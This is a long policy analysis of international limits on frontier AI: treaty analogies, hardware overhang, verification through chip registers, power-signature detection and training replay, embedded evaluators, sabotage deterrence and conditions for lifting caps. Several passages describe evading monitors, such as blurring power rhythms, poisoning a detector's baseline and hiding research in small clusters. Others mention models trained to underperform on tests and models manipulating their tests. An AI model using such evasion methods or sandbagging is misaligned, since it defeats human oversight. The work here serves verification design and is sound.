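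### Cruisers and the nuclear option

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows both effects. It capped the total tonnage of each signatory's battleships and aircraft carriers, and largely stopped the construction of new battleships for more than a decade. It limited cruisers, which are smaller and faster, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but navies could build as many as they liked.

All five signatories soon built cruisers at or near the maximum, because an admiral who ordered a 7,000-ton ship had to expect it to meet a 10,000-ton one. Britain, Japan and the United States did not agree on totals for cruisers until the London Naval Treaty of 1930. Comments on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* describe other ways around the limits: American designers got more performance from the permitted weight, Italy misreported its ships' weights, and Japan eventually left the treaty.

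The treaty restrained the most expensive race, as defenders of a ceiling would expect, but navies then competed more in the ships they could still build. An AI ceiling could have the same gap if it limited how capable each model may be but not how many copies a company may run. Companies would have a strong reason to build models just below the limit and buy as many chips as possible to run copies of them.

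Some states have long been able to build a nuclear weapon quickly but have not done so. Japan has the necessary industry and more than 8 tonnes of separated plutonium on its own territory, enough for about 1,000 weapons at the 8 kilograms that international inspectors assume for each. Yet it has remained without nuclear weapons for decades, under American protection and international inspection.

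The limits on Iran were much less stable. The 2015 nuclear agreement restricted its enriched uranium and centrifuges so that it would need about a year, instead of two or three months, to make enough material for one weapon. The United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and the time it would need fell to weeks or less. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

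The comparison suggests that a short breakout time is tolerable when crossing the line would gain little and rivals trust the state not to cross it. A few Japanese bombs would not stop China from retaliating, so a breakout would not be decisive. Superintelligence might be decisive, and the United States and China don't trust each other the way Japan's allies trust Japan. Their situation would therefore be closer to Iran's, and a rival's lawful preparations might look like a reason to attack.

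### The jump when a limit lifts

Computing power that companies accumulate under a ceiling could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the ceiling ends. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* calls this hardware overhang. If governments banned all progress for five years and then lifted the ban completely, developers could immediately train models with far more computing power than before.

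The essay looked for the same pattern in other technologies and found only one clear case, a brief one in land speed records. One commenter proposed American aircraft carriers, whose numbers rose about eightfold in the Second World War after years of treaty limits. A reply pointed out that the war itself explains the increase, and the available figures on naval tonnage were unreliable. There have been few deliberate pauses in important technologies, so the lack of examples is weak evidence about AI.

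Gan's model gives a rough idea of the jump's size. If computing power doubles every six months, it grows 64-fold in three years. Research speed in the model rises with the square root of computing power, so it grows eightfold. Progress that would have taken 12 months before the freeze then takes about two. AI would still be less advanced than it would have been without the freeze, but people would have much less time to react to each new AI system.

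This probably overstates the growth in computing power, because companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them to train better models. But it leaves out better algorithms, which companies could also save for later. The jump would be largest if customer demand kept data centres growing and researchers kept finding methods they weren't allowed to use at full scale.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* lists how a limit ends among the main considerations. If governments lift the limit gradually, they can keep each increase in training small. If it collapses, they lose that control, because each party has to assume the others are already using everything they have saved.

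### Wider margins and caps on growth

One remedy is to set the limit far below the dangerous level, as Scher and colleagues propose. In the worked example, each further halving of the limit adds 3.6 months of breakout time at normal speed, or 1.2 months if research runs three times as fast. But a wider margin also rules out more AI that would be useful, and growing computing power will eventually erase the margin.

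Governments could cap the growth of computing power as well as the ability of models. In Gan's agreement model, the time available to respond shrinks only because capacity keeps growing. When capacity doubles every three months instead of every six, cooperation lasts 10.9 months instead of 18.9. Wenger's proposed cap on new data centres would slow this growth and leave less computing power for a sudden jump.

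A cap on the speed of progress might create less pressure than a fixed ceiling. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China that would ban very rapid progress driven by automated AI research. Progress would continue at a pace closer to the historical one and reach superintelligence around 2040.

Cheating gains less under such a cap than under a full stop. If the rule allows half of full speed and a cheater escapes notice for four months, it gains two months of full-speed progress over the others instead of four. Rodriguez and Cox, who also describe Plan A, report the claim that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. That is more plausible if the open projects keep advancing. Under a fixed ceiling they do not advance, so even a slow secret project would eventually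 pass them.

Plan A also calls for complete transparency about research, which would make it harder to save up unused methods. In Gan's model of competing laboratories, publishing every finding immediately removes the reason to race, because nobody can get ahead. But publishing findings would also help countries outside the agreement.

The parties could also commit to equal safety research. In Gan's agreement model, this makes cooperation more valuable and extends it from 18.9 months to 25.5, provided the countries can check each other's work using few resources.

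A limit that binds only the leader may do harm. When the follower keeps racing in this model, a ceiling on the leader's monthly risk raises the overall chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader most near the end, when AI is already dangerous, which gives the follower time to catch up. The world then has two very capable AI programmes instead of one, and for longer. This result depends partly on Gan's assumption that the danger ends when either country finishes, but the result is a reason to slow down earlier and to include the closest rivals in any limit.

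## Whether rivals could observe that the limit is kept

A limit can last only if the parties can detect a breach in time to respond. What they need to observe depends on what the limit restricts.

| Limit on | What an inspector has to observe | What a party could hide | How a false alarm could arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Every strong model, including those a company uses only internally | An undeclared model, or one trained to do badly on the tests | A model has seen the test questions and scores above its real ability |
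| Process | Whether people or agents led the research | Small experiments, or research recorded as product work | A customer's agent improves an ordinary training script |
| Inputs | Where the chips are and how much training they have done | A secret data centre, or a large run split between several sites | A regular stream of customer work draws power in the same rhythm as training |

An inspector checking a limit on ability can't search for a hidden model, because a trained model is only a file, and the largest open-weight ones would fit on one hard drive. The inspector would have to detect the training instead, which takes many chips and a lot of electricity. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that even developers find many properties of their models hard to verify, and names computing power as one of the most promising things to check. Verification plans therefore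 tend to start with the chips, whatever the limit restricts.

### Finding the chips

Under MIRI's draft agreement, each country would give an international technical body a register of its clusters, listing the type, number and location of their chips, and update it at least every 90 days. It would also give 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips. Other countries would look for clusters missing from the register. The table shows how quickly Scher and colleagues think governments could register clusters of each size, and which methods would help foreign governments check.

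| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach the draft's training ban | Target for registration | Methods most useful to foreign governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, electricity use, sales records, inspections |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, electricity use, sales records, inspections |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, inspections, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |
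| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | Sales records, inspections, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Sales records, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |

Satellites can detect large computing clusters, but small ones don't look distinctive from above. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts and need power lines and cooling equipment that are visible in satellite photographs. Sixteen draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car.

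Governments could already use satellites, sales records and electricity data to check whether rivals are keeping the limit. Sales records would reveal who chip makers' customers are, and a full register would reveal the location of military and intelligence computing. The draft allows less intrusive inspections at sensitive sites, but a government that wanted to cheat would probably do so at one of those sites.

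New chips are easier to count than old ones because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors that go into AI chips, and two or three companies dominate the special memory they use. But China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories.

Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. An inventory that covered 99% of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents would miss 200,000, about as many as Anthropic may have used to train Mythos. Scattered chips would be hard to combine for a large training run, but they would be plenty for research. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, covers only specialised AI chips and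 leaves open whether people could also use consumer graphics cards to break an agreement.

### Checking what declared chips do

Under the draft, a declared data centre would have inspectors and tamper-proof cameras, and its power, heat and network traffic would be measured. The owner would declare what the chips were doing, and the inspectors would check whether that was true. The owner would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not establish.

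Measuring power use is promising because inspectors can clamp a meter to a cable without trusting the owner's software. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Inference, the running of a finished model, usually has no such rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a program that follows the rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations, five minutes of data were enough to detect at least 96% of training runs that operators did not try to hide, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute periods without training. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

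A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% rate would mean about three false alarms a day at every honest site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the periods. For each one they calculate p, the share of honest periods that look at least as suspicious, and convert it into

e = 1 / (2√p)

The inspectors multiply these values as the day goes on and raise an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A period that looks more suspicious than 99% of honest ones has an e of 5, and five of those in a row are enough to trigger the alarm (5^5 = 3,125). A typical honest period has an e of about 0.7, which lowers the product. In theory, this keeps the chance of accusing an honest site below 1 in 1,000, however long the inspectors watch.

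An operator can blur the rhythm, but the method that hid training best nearly doubled the computing needed to reach the same result, and the program still caught 87% of such runs within a day. However, Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre and had to build their own model of how inference uses power. Some legitimate work, such as processing documents in bulk, might also have a regular rhythm. Watching for longer would not prevent these false alarms, because a site that ran such a job every night would look as if it were training every night.

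A more serious problem for a narrow limit is that an experiment on a few chips in a commercial data centre would not stand out. The simulated training run uses about 90% of the AI equipment's peak power, and the simulation treats smaller training jobs as normal background. Such experiments matter because about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less than eight H100s' worth of computing capacity to develop, according to an estimate cited in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026).

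A sensor on every GPU (the chip that most AI runs on) could detect small experiments. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one GPU and trained a detector only on recordings of permitted work, so anything unfamiliar would raise an alarm. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a site with 10,000 GPUs would produce over 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore alarms that came from only a few GPUs, but they would miss the small experiments.

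The detector also needs untampered recordings to learn from. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level, the detector missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes recording the permitted work on the inspectors' own chips. This would prevent such tampering, but the recordings would then have to match the behavior of chips elsewhere.

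Governments could also try to make large training runs impossible by slowing the connections between chips. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange large amounts of data repeatedly, so training needs much faster connections than inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* puts the speed of the cables between server racks at about 400 gigabytes a second, and suggests a limit as low as 100 kilobytes a second for AI that only outputs text. Sending a one-terabyte model takes 2.5 seconds at the first speed and nearly four months at the second.

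MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes a working prototype of an interconnect limit, tested on AI chips with both honest and dishonest workloads. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls the approach promising but says it has numerous drawbacks, and that people will probably get better at training across many small sites. A limit on connections between servers would also leave most small experiments unaffected, because eight H100s fit in a single server.

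Special hardware might eventually let inspectors learn more while exposing fewer secrets. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a second processor, in a tamper-proof enclosure, that would record how much computing a chip did and on what data. The processor would wipe its secrets if someone broke in. It could also prove that the chip had not done certain work, by accounting for all of the chip's time. Scher and colleagues expect secure on-chip mechanisms to take two to five years to develop, and governments would then have to install them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges that such devices reveal nothing about data centres that don't have them.

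### Rerunning a sample of the work

Inspectors could also repeat some of the work that a company declares. In a method called proof-of-learning, the developer regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model and records which data it used in between. An inspector starts from one saved copy, repeats the next stretch of training, and checks that the result matches the following copy. If a share f of the stretches is false and the inspector repeats n of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

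1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the stretches are false, 300 reruns catch the developer 95% of the time. For a training run with 100,000 stretches, the reruns would take 0.3% of the original computing.

*OVIG* (2026) describes replay as more direct evidence than tests of the finished model, which may not reveal that a developer departed from the declared training. Cryptographic proofs could give stronger guarantees, but they still take too much computation for routine use on large models. Replay exposes more of the developer's information than any meter does, because the inspector needs the code, the data and the unfinished model. MIRI's draft would let inspectors do this work at the training site but not take any data away.

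Reruns test only the work that a developer declares. To catch undeclared work, inspectors would have to account for the rest of the chips' time. Undeclared work on eight chips would occupy 0.08% of a 10,000-chip data centre, and breakdowns and idle time could easily take up more than that.

### Telling research from customer use

Suppose a data centre runs two copies of the same coding agent, one speeding up the training script for a bank's fraud detector and the other speeding up the script for Anthropic's next model. Both use the same kind of chip in the same way, and both would look like inference on a power meter. Scher and colleagues concede that it is much easier to verify whether someone is training a new AI than whether an existing one is doing forbidden research.

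Who receives a data centre's output is one clue to whether it is being used for AI research, because customers' results leave the data centre while a laboratory's research results stay within the company. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of all the data that passes between a cluster and the outside world. Inspectors could use it to check a company's account of its traffic, although the proposal does not cover how to decide whether declared work is permitted. The destination is weak evidence, because AI companies also keep the results of plenty of ordinary product work by their own agents in-house, and a company could send forbidden research through a contractor that looks like a customer. Checking destinations would also reveal who a company's customers are and how much each one uses.

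Repeated training runs are better evidence. A research agent changes some code, trains a small model, checks the score and tries again, while an agent fixing a website never trains anything. But the bank's agent follows the same cycle. A cheat could also run the experiments at a small secret site and use the declared data centre only for the agents' reading and writing.

The share of computing that goes to research is another clue. Anthropic already publishes part of this breakdown as one of its three measurements. Inspectors could check the computing a company says it uses for customers against its sales. However, the research share can rise without any additional research. If a company uses 30 units of computing for research and 70 for customers, and customer demand falls to 40 units, the research share rises from 30% to 43%. A small share can also be enough to discover a better training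 method.

Inspectors would learn more by reading what the agents write, or having another AI read it. Many AI companies already scan their customers' requests for prohibited uses, and Scher thinks they could add AI research to the list with little difficulty. Proving to outsiders that the scan covers everything would be much harder. The scan would also be the most intrusive check on customers, because it would read their private code.

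False alarms would be a problem here too. Suppose 1 in 10,000 sessions is forbidden research, and the scan catches 99% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of a million sessions, it would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag 9,999, so only about 1 alarm in 100 would be real. Inspectors could narrow the search by first investigating flagged sessions that also started training runs, but many of the remaining false alarms would come from businesses like the bank.

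Governments could make compliance easier to observe by requiring companies to keep research and customer work in separate data centres. Inspectors could then watch the research site closely and allow only approved models and slow connections at the customer site. But AI agents at the customer site could still write research code, and a few kilobytes of text are enough to carry a new idea between the sites.

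### What embedded evaluators do now

An evaluator who works inside a company can ask who led a project, which a meter cannot measure. American companies began to admit such evaluators in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture also act as evaluators. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, but Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

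This is much closer access than METR had before. For its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR worked from a version that included five passages the public could not see, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one agreement, under which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to undermine the safeguards on themselves or their successors during training, testing and use within the company. OpenAI has agreed that they may publicly explain the limits of their work. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.

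According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the main reason for evaluators to work inside a company is that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. But Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies largely ignore their findings.

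The record is short, but METR's study of how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated shows that outsiders with access can learn things that satellites can't reveal. However, these evaluators assess risks with the company's permission, and none enforces a limit. Six people also can't follow the tens of thousands of agents that Anthropic runs at once, so they must rely largely on its logs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, stations only two inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, but the plant's operator can't send them away, and a reactor changes much more slowly than an AI laboratory.

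### Whether China could accept or offer something similar

Wagman (2026), a Harvard Kennedy School fellow and former chair of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that evaluators inside companies do not solve the problem of trust between rival states. Beijing would have little reason to believe an American nonprofit's report that Anthropic had slowed down, and Washington would probably trust a Chinese evaluator just as little.

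MIRI's draft would therefore place both American and Chinese auditors in selected high-risk organisations. China has accepted something comparable under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it joined in 1997 and which sends international inspectors to its chemical plants. An AI laboratory is harder to open to a rival, because an inspector who learns a new training method will still know it after leaving. Anthropic already redacts METR's evidence to keep it from other developers, and it would have more to fear from an auditor who worked for one of those developers' governments.

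The United States would find this difficult too. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even within the United States. If Washington asked China to admit American evaluators, it would have to exempt Chinese evaluators from this law and from orders like the one that cut off foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models.

China could more easily offer checks that reveal less. A power meter at a data centre shows roughly when training happens but little about how the training works. Inspectors could come from a list that both governments had approved, as the draft requires for inspections of suspicious sites. Chinese companies already publish the weights of many of their best models, so anyone can test those models, though not the ones the companies keep private. These checks would suit a cap on training better than a limit on automated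 research, which is hard to verify without someone inside the laboratory.

### Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies

Evaluators and meters can't help with an undeclared project. Scher, who lists 28 ways to verify restrictions on research, thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be the best way to find one. Both methods are ready to use. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. MIRI's draft would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

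Inspectors could also interview researchers, as they already interview staff at chemical plants. So few people have the skills to advance frontier AI that governments could keep in touch with many of them. Interviews and tips can expose military or commercial secrets unrelated to a breach, and large rewards for tips may attract false accusations. Lie detectors would not settle who is telling the truth, because scientists have not established that they are reliable.

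Since the SALT I agreement of 1972 between the United States and the Soviet Union, several arms control treaties have forbidden each side to interfere with the satellites and sensors that the other uses for verification. MIRI's draft contains the same rule. It also lets the United States and China each run its own verification effort, with full access to what the international body learns.

If intelligence pointed to a suspicious building, a country could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours of approval. But approval requires a consensus of the agreement's Executive Council, on which the United States and China both sit, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Blocking one would look bad, but it wouldn't show what was in the building. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, the accused country has no right to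 refuse a challenge inspection, though no country has yet requested one.

Automated research weakens human sources in particular. A secret project that once needed dozens of specialists might need only a few people and a cluster of chips, so fewer people could report it or attract attention by suddenly disappearing from public work. Scher expects that once AI can do most AI research by itself, a secret project will need computing power but no human experts.

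### The case for a pact without trust

Wagman argues that the United States and China can cooperate without trusting each other or sharing values, because neither benefits from a catastrophe such as losing control of an AI system that can copy itself, build its own successors or help someone make a biological weapon. Under Wagman's proposal, they would agree in advance on warning signs, and on which steps in development would slow down or stop if those signs appeared, rather than negotiate a permanent speed limit. Perfect verification is impossible, so the aim would be to make cheating risky enough, and its consequences bad enough, that each side does better by complying.

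This is a sound account of what verification has to achieve. In Gan's illustrative model, even a 32% chance of discovery in time was enough to deter cheating. But most of Wagman's warning signs would be hard for a rival to observe. An outsider could detect a large increase in the use of chips, but would need access to the laboratory to see a rapid rise in the amount of AI research that AI does by itself, attempts by models to manipulate their tests, or practices that make development harder for people to follow.

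The reply to Wagman is that research ideas leave little trace. A new training method may be a few lines of code that someone can memorise, and eight H100 chips may be enough to test it. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. If a government thinks a rival could do such research with little risk of discovery, the threat of punishment will not reassure it.

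Ideas are easier to detect when someone uses them. Many methods that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers working in secret would eventually want a large cluster, and inspectors would be monitoring most of those. Scher therefore recommends checking all training on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. Inspectors could also test new models for improvements that the declared work does not explain, although nobody can yet predict accurately how capable a model should be. Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because most people and companies obey the law.

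Wagman's argument is therefore stronger for large training runs than for research. A party that trains a forbidden model in a declared data centre runs a real risk of discovery, but one that only collects better methods may escape notice for years. It could then use all those improvements at once when it starts a large training run.

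## Responding to a breach and deciding when to lift the limit

Detecting a breach does little good unless the other parties can stop it or penalize the cheater. No higher authority can enforce an agreement between the United States and China, so each will keep it only if it expects to lose more than it gains by breaking it.

### From written questions to air strikes

Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a country that suspects another of cheating first asks it to explain. The accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which they modelled this procedure, allows ten days for an answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the accuser can go to the Executive Council, which can order further investigation. If the council finds a violation, it can require closer monitoring, make the offender give up AI hardware,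 call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions".

These actions include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. A country may take them only against attempts to build or deploy superintelligence. Except in emergencies, it must first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must also limit harm to civilians, publish its reasons, and stop once the threat has gone. It may not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. The other members promise in advance not to retaliate against a justified attack or treat it as aggression.

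Even five days may be too long. In the earlier example of a company that could do research at triple speed, the others had only about six days to respond under monthly inspections. A cluster of 100,000 H100s can do enough training to reach the draft's ban in three hours, and could do 40 times that much in five days. A country could skip the early steps in an emergency, but it would then have little time to check its evidence.

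The council's voting rule is a bigger weakness. According to MIRI's summary, the council acts by unanimous consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself, just as it could block an inspection. A country can take a Protective Action without the council's permission. The council reviews the action only afterwards, and a member that had launched an attack could veto any criticism of it. Enforcement between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, therefore depends on whether each is willing to act alone. Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement can stop a country from doing what it thinks its security requires. They included the military clause because they consider deterrence central to the agreement, and because stating it openly let them attach conditions.

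Scher and colleagues base the right to strike on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. The article refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", and lawyers dispute whether it covers pre-emptive attacks. The precedents they cite include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in June 2025. Neither country had nuclear weapons, so bombing a Chinese or American data centre would be much riskier.

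### Deterrence by sabotage

States can also threaten each other's AI projects without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence unopposed. A state that alone had superintelligence might be able to disable other countries' nuclear deterrents, so its rivals would rather sabotage its project than trust its promises. If every state expects this sabotage, each has little reason to try to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja defend the argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

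The paper's name for this is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, each side threatens to stop the other's project before it succeeds, whereas in nuclear deterrence each side threatens to retaliate after an attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a situation may arise by default, but would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could sabotage it.

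Hendrycks and Khoja's main proposed trigger is fully autonomous AI research, so MAIM would enforce one version of a narrow limit. States would begin with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centres. They would discuss the triggers in advance and, ideally, let each other verify what their AI projects were doing.

Critics doubt that states would know when to act. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. David Abecassis, who later helped to write the draft agreement, argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that automated research has no such line. A state could automate its research gradually, without any single step that seemed to justify an attack. States are also meant to gain access to each other's projects by threatening sabotage, but they need that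 access to know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence often works without an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not defined "sufficiently", yet no rival has taken down the US power grid. But a vague threat is less likely to deter something that a rival could do unnoticed. Everyone would notice a national blackout, while outsiders know how much of Anthropic's research Claude leads only because Anthropic published the figure.

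A state might also attack by mistake. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND warn that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold worries that a sudden advance in AI could catch states off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers, and that a planned series of responses is safer than an improvised one. This is a good reply if the alternative is an unrestricted race, but a weaker one if the alternative is a treaty with inspections, which would give governments better evidence before they had to decide. Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a route to such a treaty, because states are unlikely to accept inspectors without a strong reason.

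The danger would grow if developers protected their projects well. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, deterrence would depend on missiles alone and become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise against protecting projects so heavily that rivals would see it as a drastic escalation. But AI companies have good reasons to improve their security, and many of the measures that keep out thieves would also keep out saboteurs. For example, Anthropic delayed its next model partly to protect its weights better, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

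Sabotage might also fail to stop a project. Developers can restore a copy of the model saved before the attack. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China slowed each other through sabotage, but neither stopped the other.

Rehman and colleagues add that giving up a project costs a state about as much as having it sabotaged, so the threat may not be worth obeying. A simple calculation shows when it would be. Let V be the value of succeeding, c the cost of the project, q the chance that sabotage stops it, and P any further punishment if it fails. A state that weighs only these gives up the project if

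q > (V − c) / (V + P)

If the project costs a twentieth of what success is worth and failure brings no further punishment, sabotage has to work at least 95% of the time to deter it. If failure also brings a punishment as large as the value of success, 48% is enough. Threatening other things a state values therefore makes unreliable sabotage a much better deterrent, but Abecassis warns that such threats are also much more likely to escalate.

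Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, and that a state determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protecting them. Even if the threats did not stop that state, they might slow it down or push it toward safer methods. These replies apply to large training runs, but not to a few researchers and agents working on eight chips in an ordinary building. Another state would have to find that project before it could sabotage it.

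### Whether a narrow limit is easier to enforce

A narrow limit forbids less than a total ban, so fewer companies have a reason to break it and governments have fewer cases to pursue. Companies also have more to lose, because a government can threaten to stop them from selling their models, a business that a total ban would already have shut down.

Proving a breach is harder. A government that considers an attack has to ask how likely its rival is to be cheating, given the evidence:

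odds after the evidence = odds before × how many times likelier the evidence is if the rival is cheating

Suppose the government initially sees a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that its rival is cheating. Under a ban on all large training runs, it might find an undeclared cluster that is clearly training a model. If that discovery is 1,000 times more likely when the rival is cheating, the probability rises to 98%. Under a ban on automated research, it might instead find an unusual rise in research computing at a lawful data centre. If that is 20 times more likely when the rival is cheating, the probability rises only to about 51%.

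Being 51% sure of a breach might justify an inspection, but hardly an air strike. Governments have acted on bad evidence before, as when the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 largely over weapons that Iraq turned out not to have. Abecassis therefore recommends setting the limit earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, where breaches are easier to observe. He accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits.

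Another option is to keep the prohibition narrow but require every large data centre to show that it is complying. Turning inspectors away would then be a breach, whatever the chips were doing. Refusal is easy to prove, and governments could respond with a mild, reversible measure, such as stopping chip deliveries, without first proving that anyone was building superintelligence. Ordinary businesses would have to put up with inspections, but they could keep their products.

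### Countries and companies outside the agreement

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but did not restrain anyone else, the next closest country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two governments could offer other countries security guarantees and access to computing power for permitted uses. They could also impose sanctions on countries that stayed out and refuse to export AI chips and chipmaking equipment to them.

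Some countries would probably still refuse to join. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it has lasted more than half a century. Holdouts could do more harm to a treaty on superintelligence, since one outsider that built superintelligence might be enough to defeat the treaty's purpose. The draft allows Protective Actions against non-members too, but non-members have not promised to accept them without retaliating.

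A company might try to evade the limit by basing itself in one country and hiring a researcher in a second to operate chips in a third. The draft makes each of the three governments responsible for stopping the part of the work that happens on its territory. If the chips are in a country outside the agreement, export controls become the main defence.

A government can punish the developer of a model with downloadable weights, but neither sanctions nor sabotage can recall the model once people have copied it. A limit would therefore have to ban publishing the weights of any model above it, and inspectors would have to test strong models before release. The best open-weight models are only about three months behind the best closed ones, so if governments adopt a limit three months after closed models have passed it, they may be too late to stop open-weight models from passing it too.

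If merely running such a model is dangerous, governments would also have to control its use, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more intrusive. Chip controls would still help, because a group with 16 H100s can run only about one copy of the largest open-weight models, while a large data centre could run thousands.

### Conditions for lifting the limit

Finke examined arms control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none that specified what would have to be achieved before it ended. They mostly specify how a dissatisfied country can leave. He then assumed a cap on training compute, signed by China and the NATO countries, and asked what should allow them to raise it. A good condition would have four properties, in this order of importance:

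1. **Accuracy.** The parties meet the condition only when they have dealt with the risks, even if companies try to game it.
2. **Sovereignty.** A country has a plausible way out if it changes its mind about AI.
3. **Verifiability.** Everyone can tell whether the parties have met the condition.
4. **Precedent.** Earlier treaties have used something similar successfully.

The order assumes that governments take AI as seriously as they took nuclear war in the 1960s. Finke grades seven options.

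| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
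| A condition to be agreed later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

A fixed date for lifting the cap is clear but has little to do with safety, and companies can prepare for it by accumulating computing power. An absence of incidents shows little about how models above the cap would behave, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents deliberately. If lifting the cap depends on a global project that must include a particular country, that country can keep the cap in place by refusing to join.

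Progress in safety is the most accurate condition for raising the cap but the hardest to define. Finke describes a test in which nobody got an AI system to produce harmful answers to all ten questions in 3,000 hours of attempts. When the developer opened the test to the public, several people did it within five days. If the parties had agreed to raise the cap based on the first result, they would have raised it too soon.

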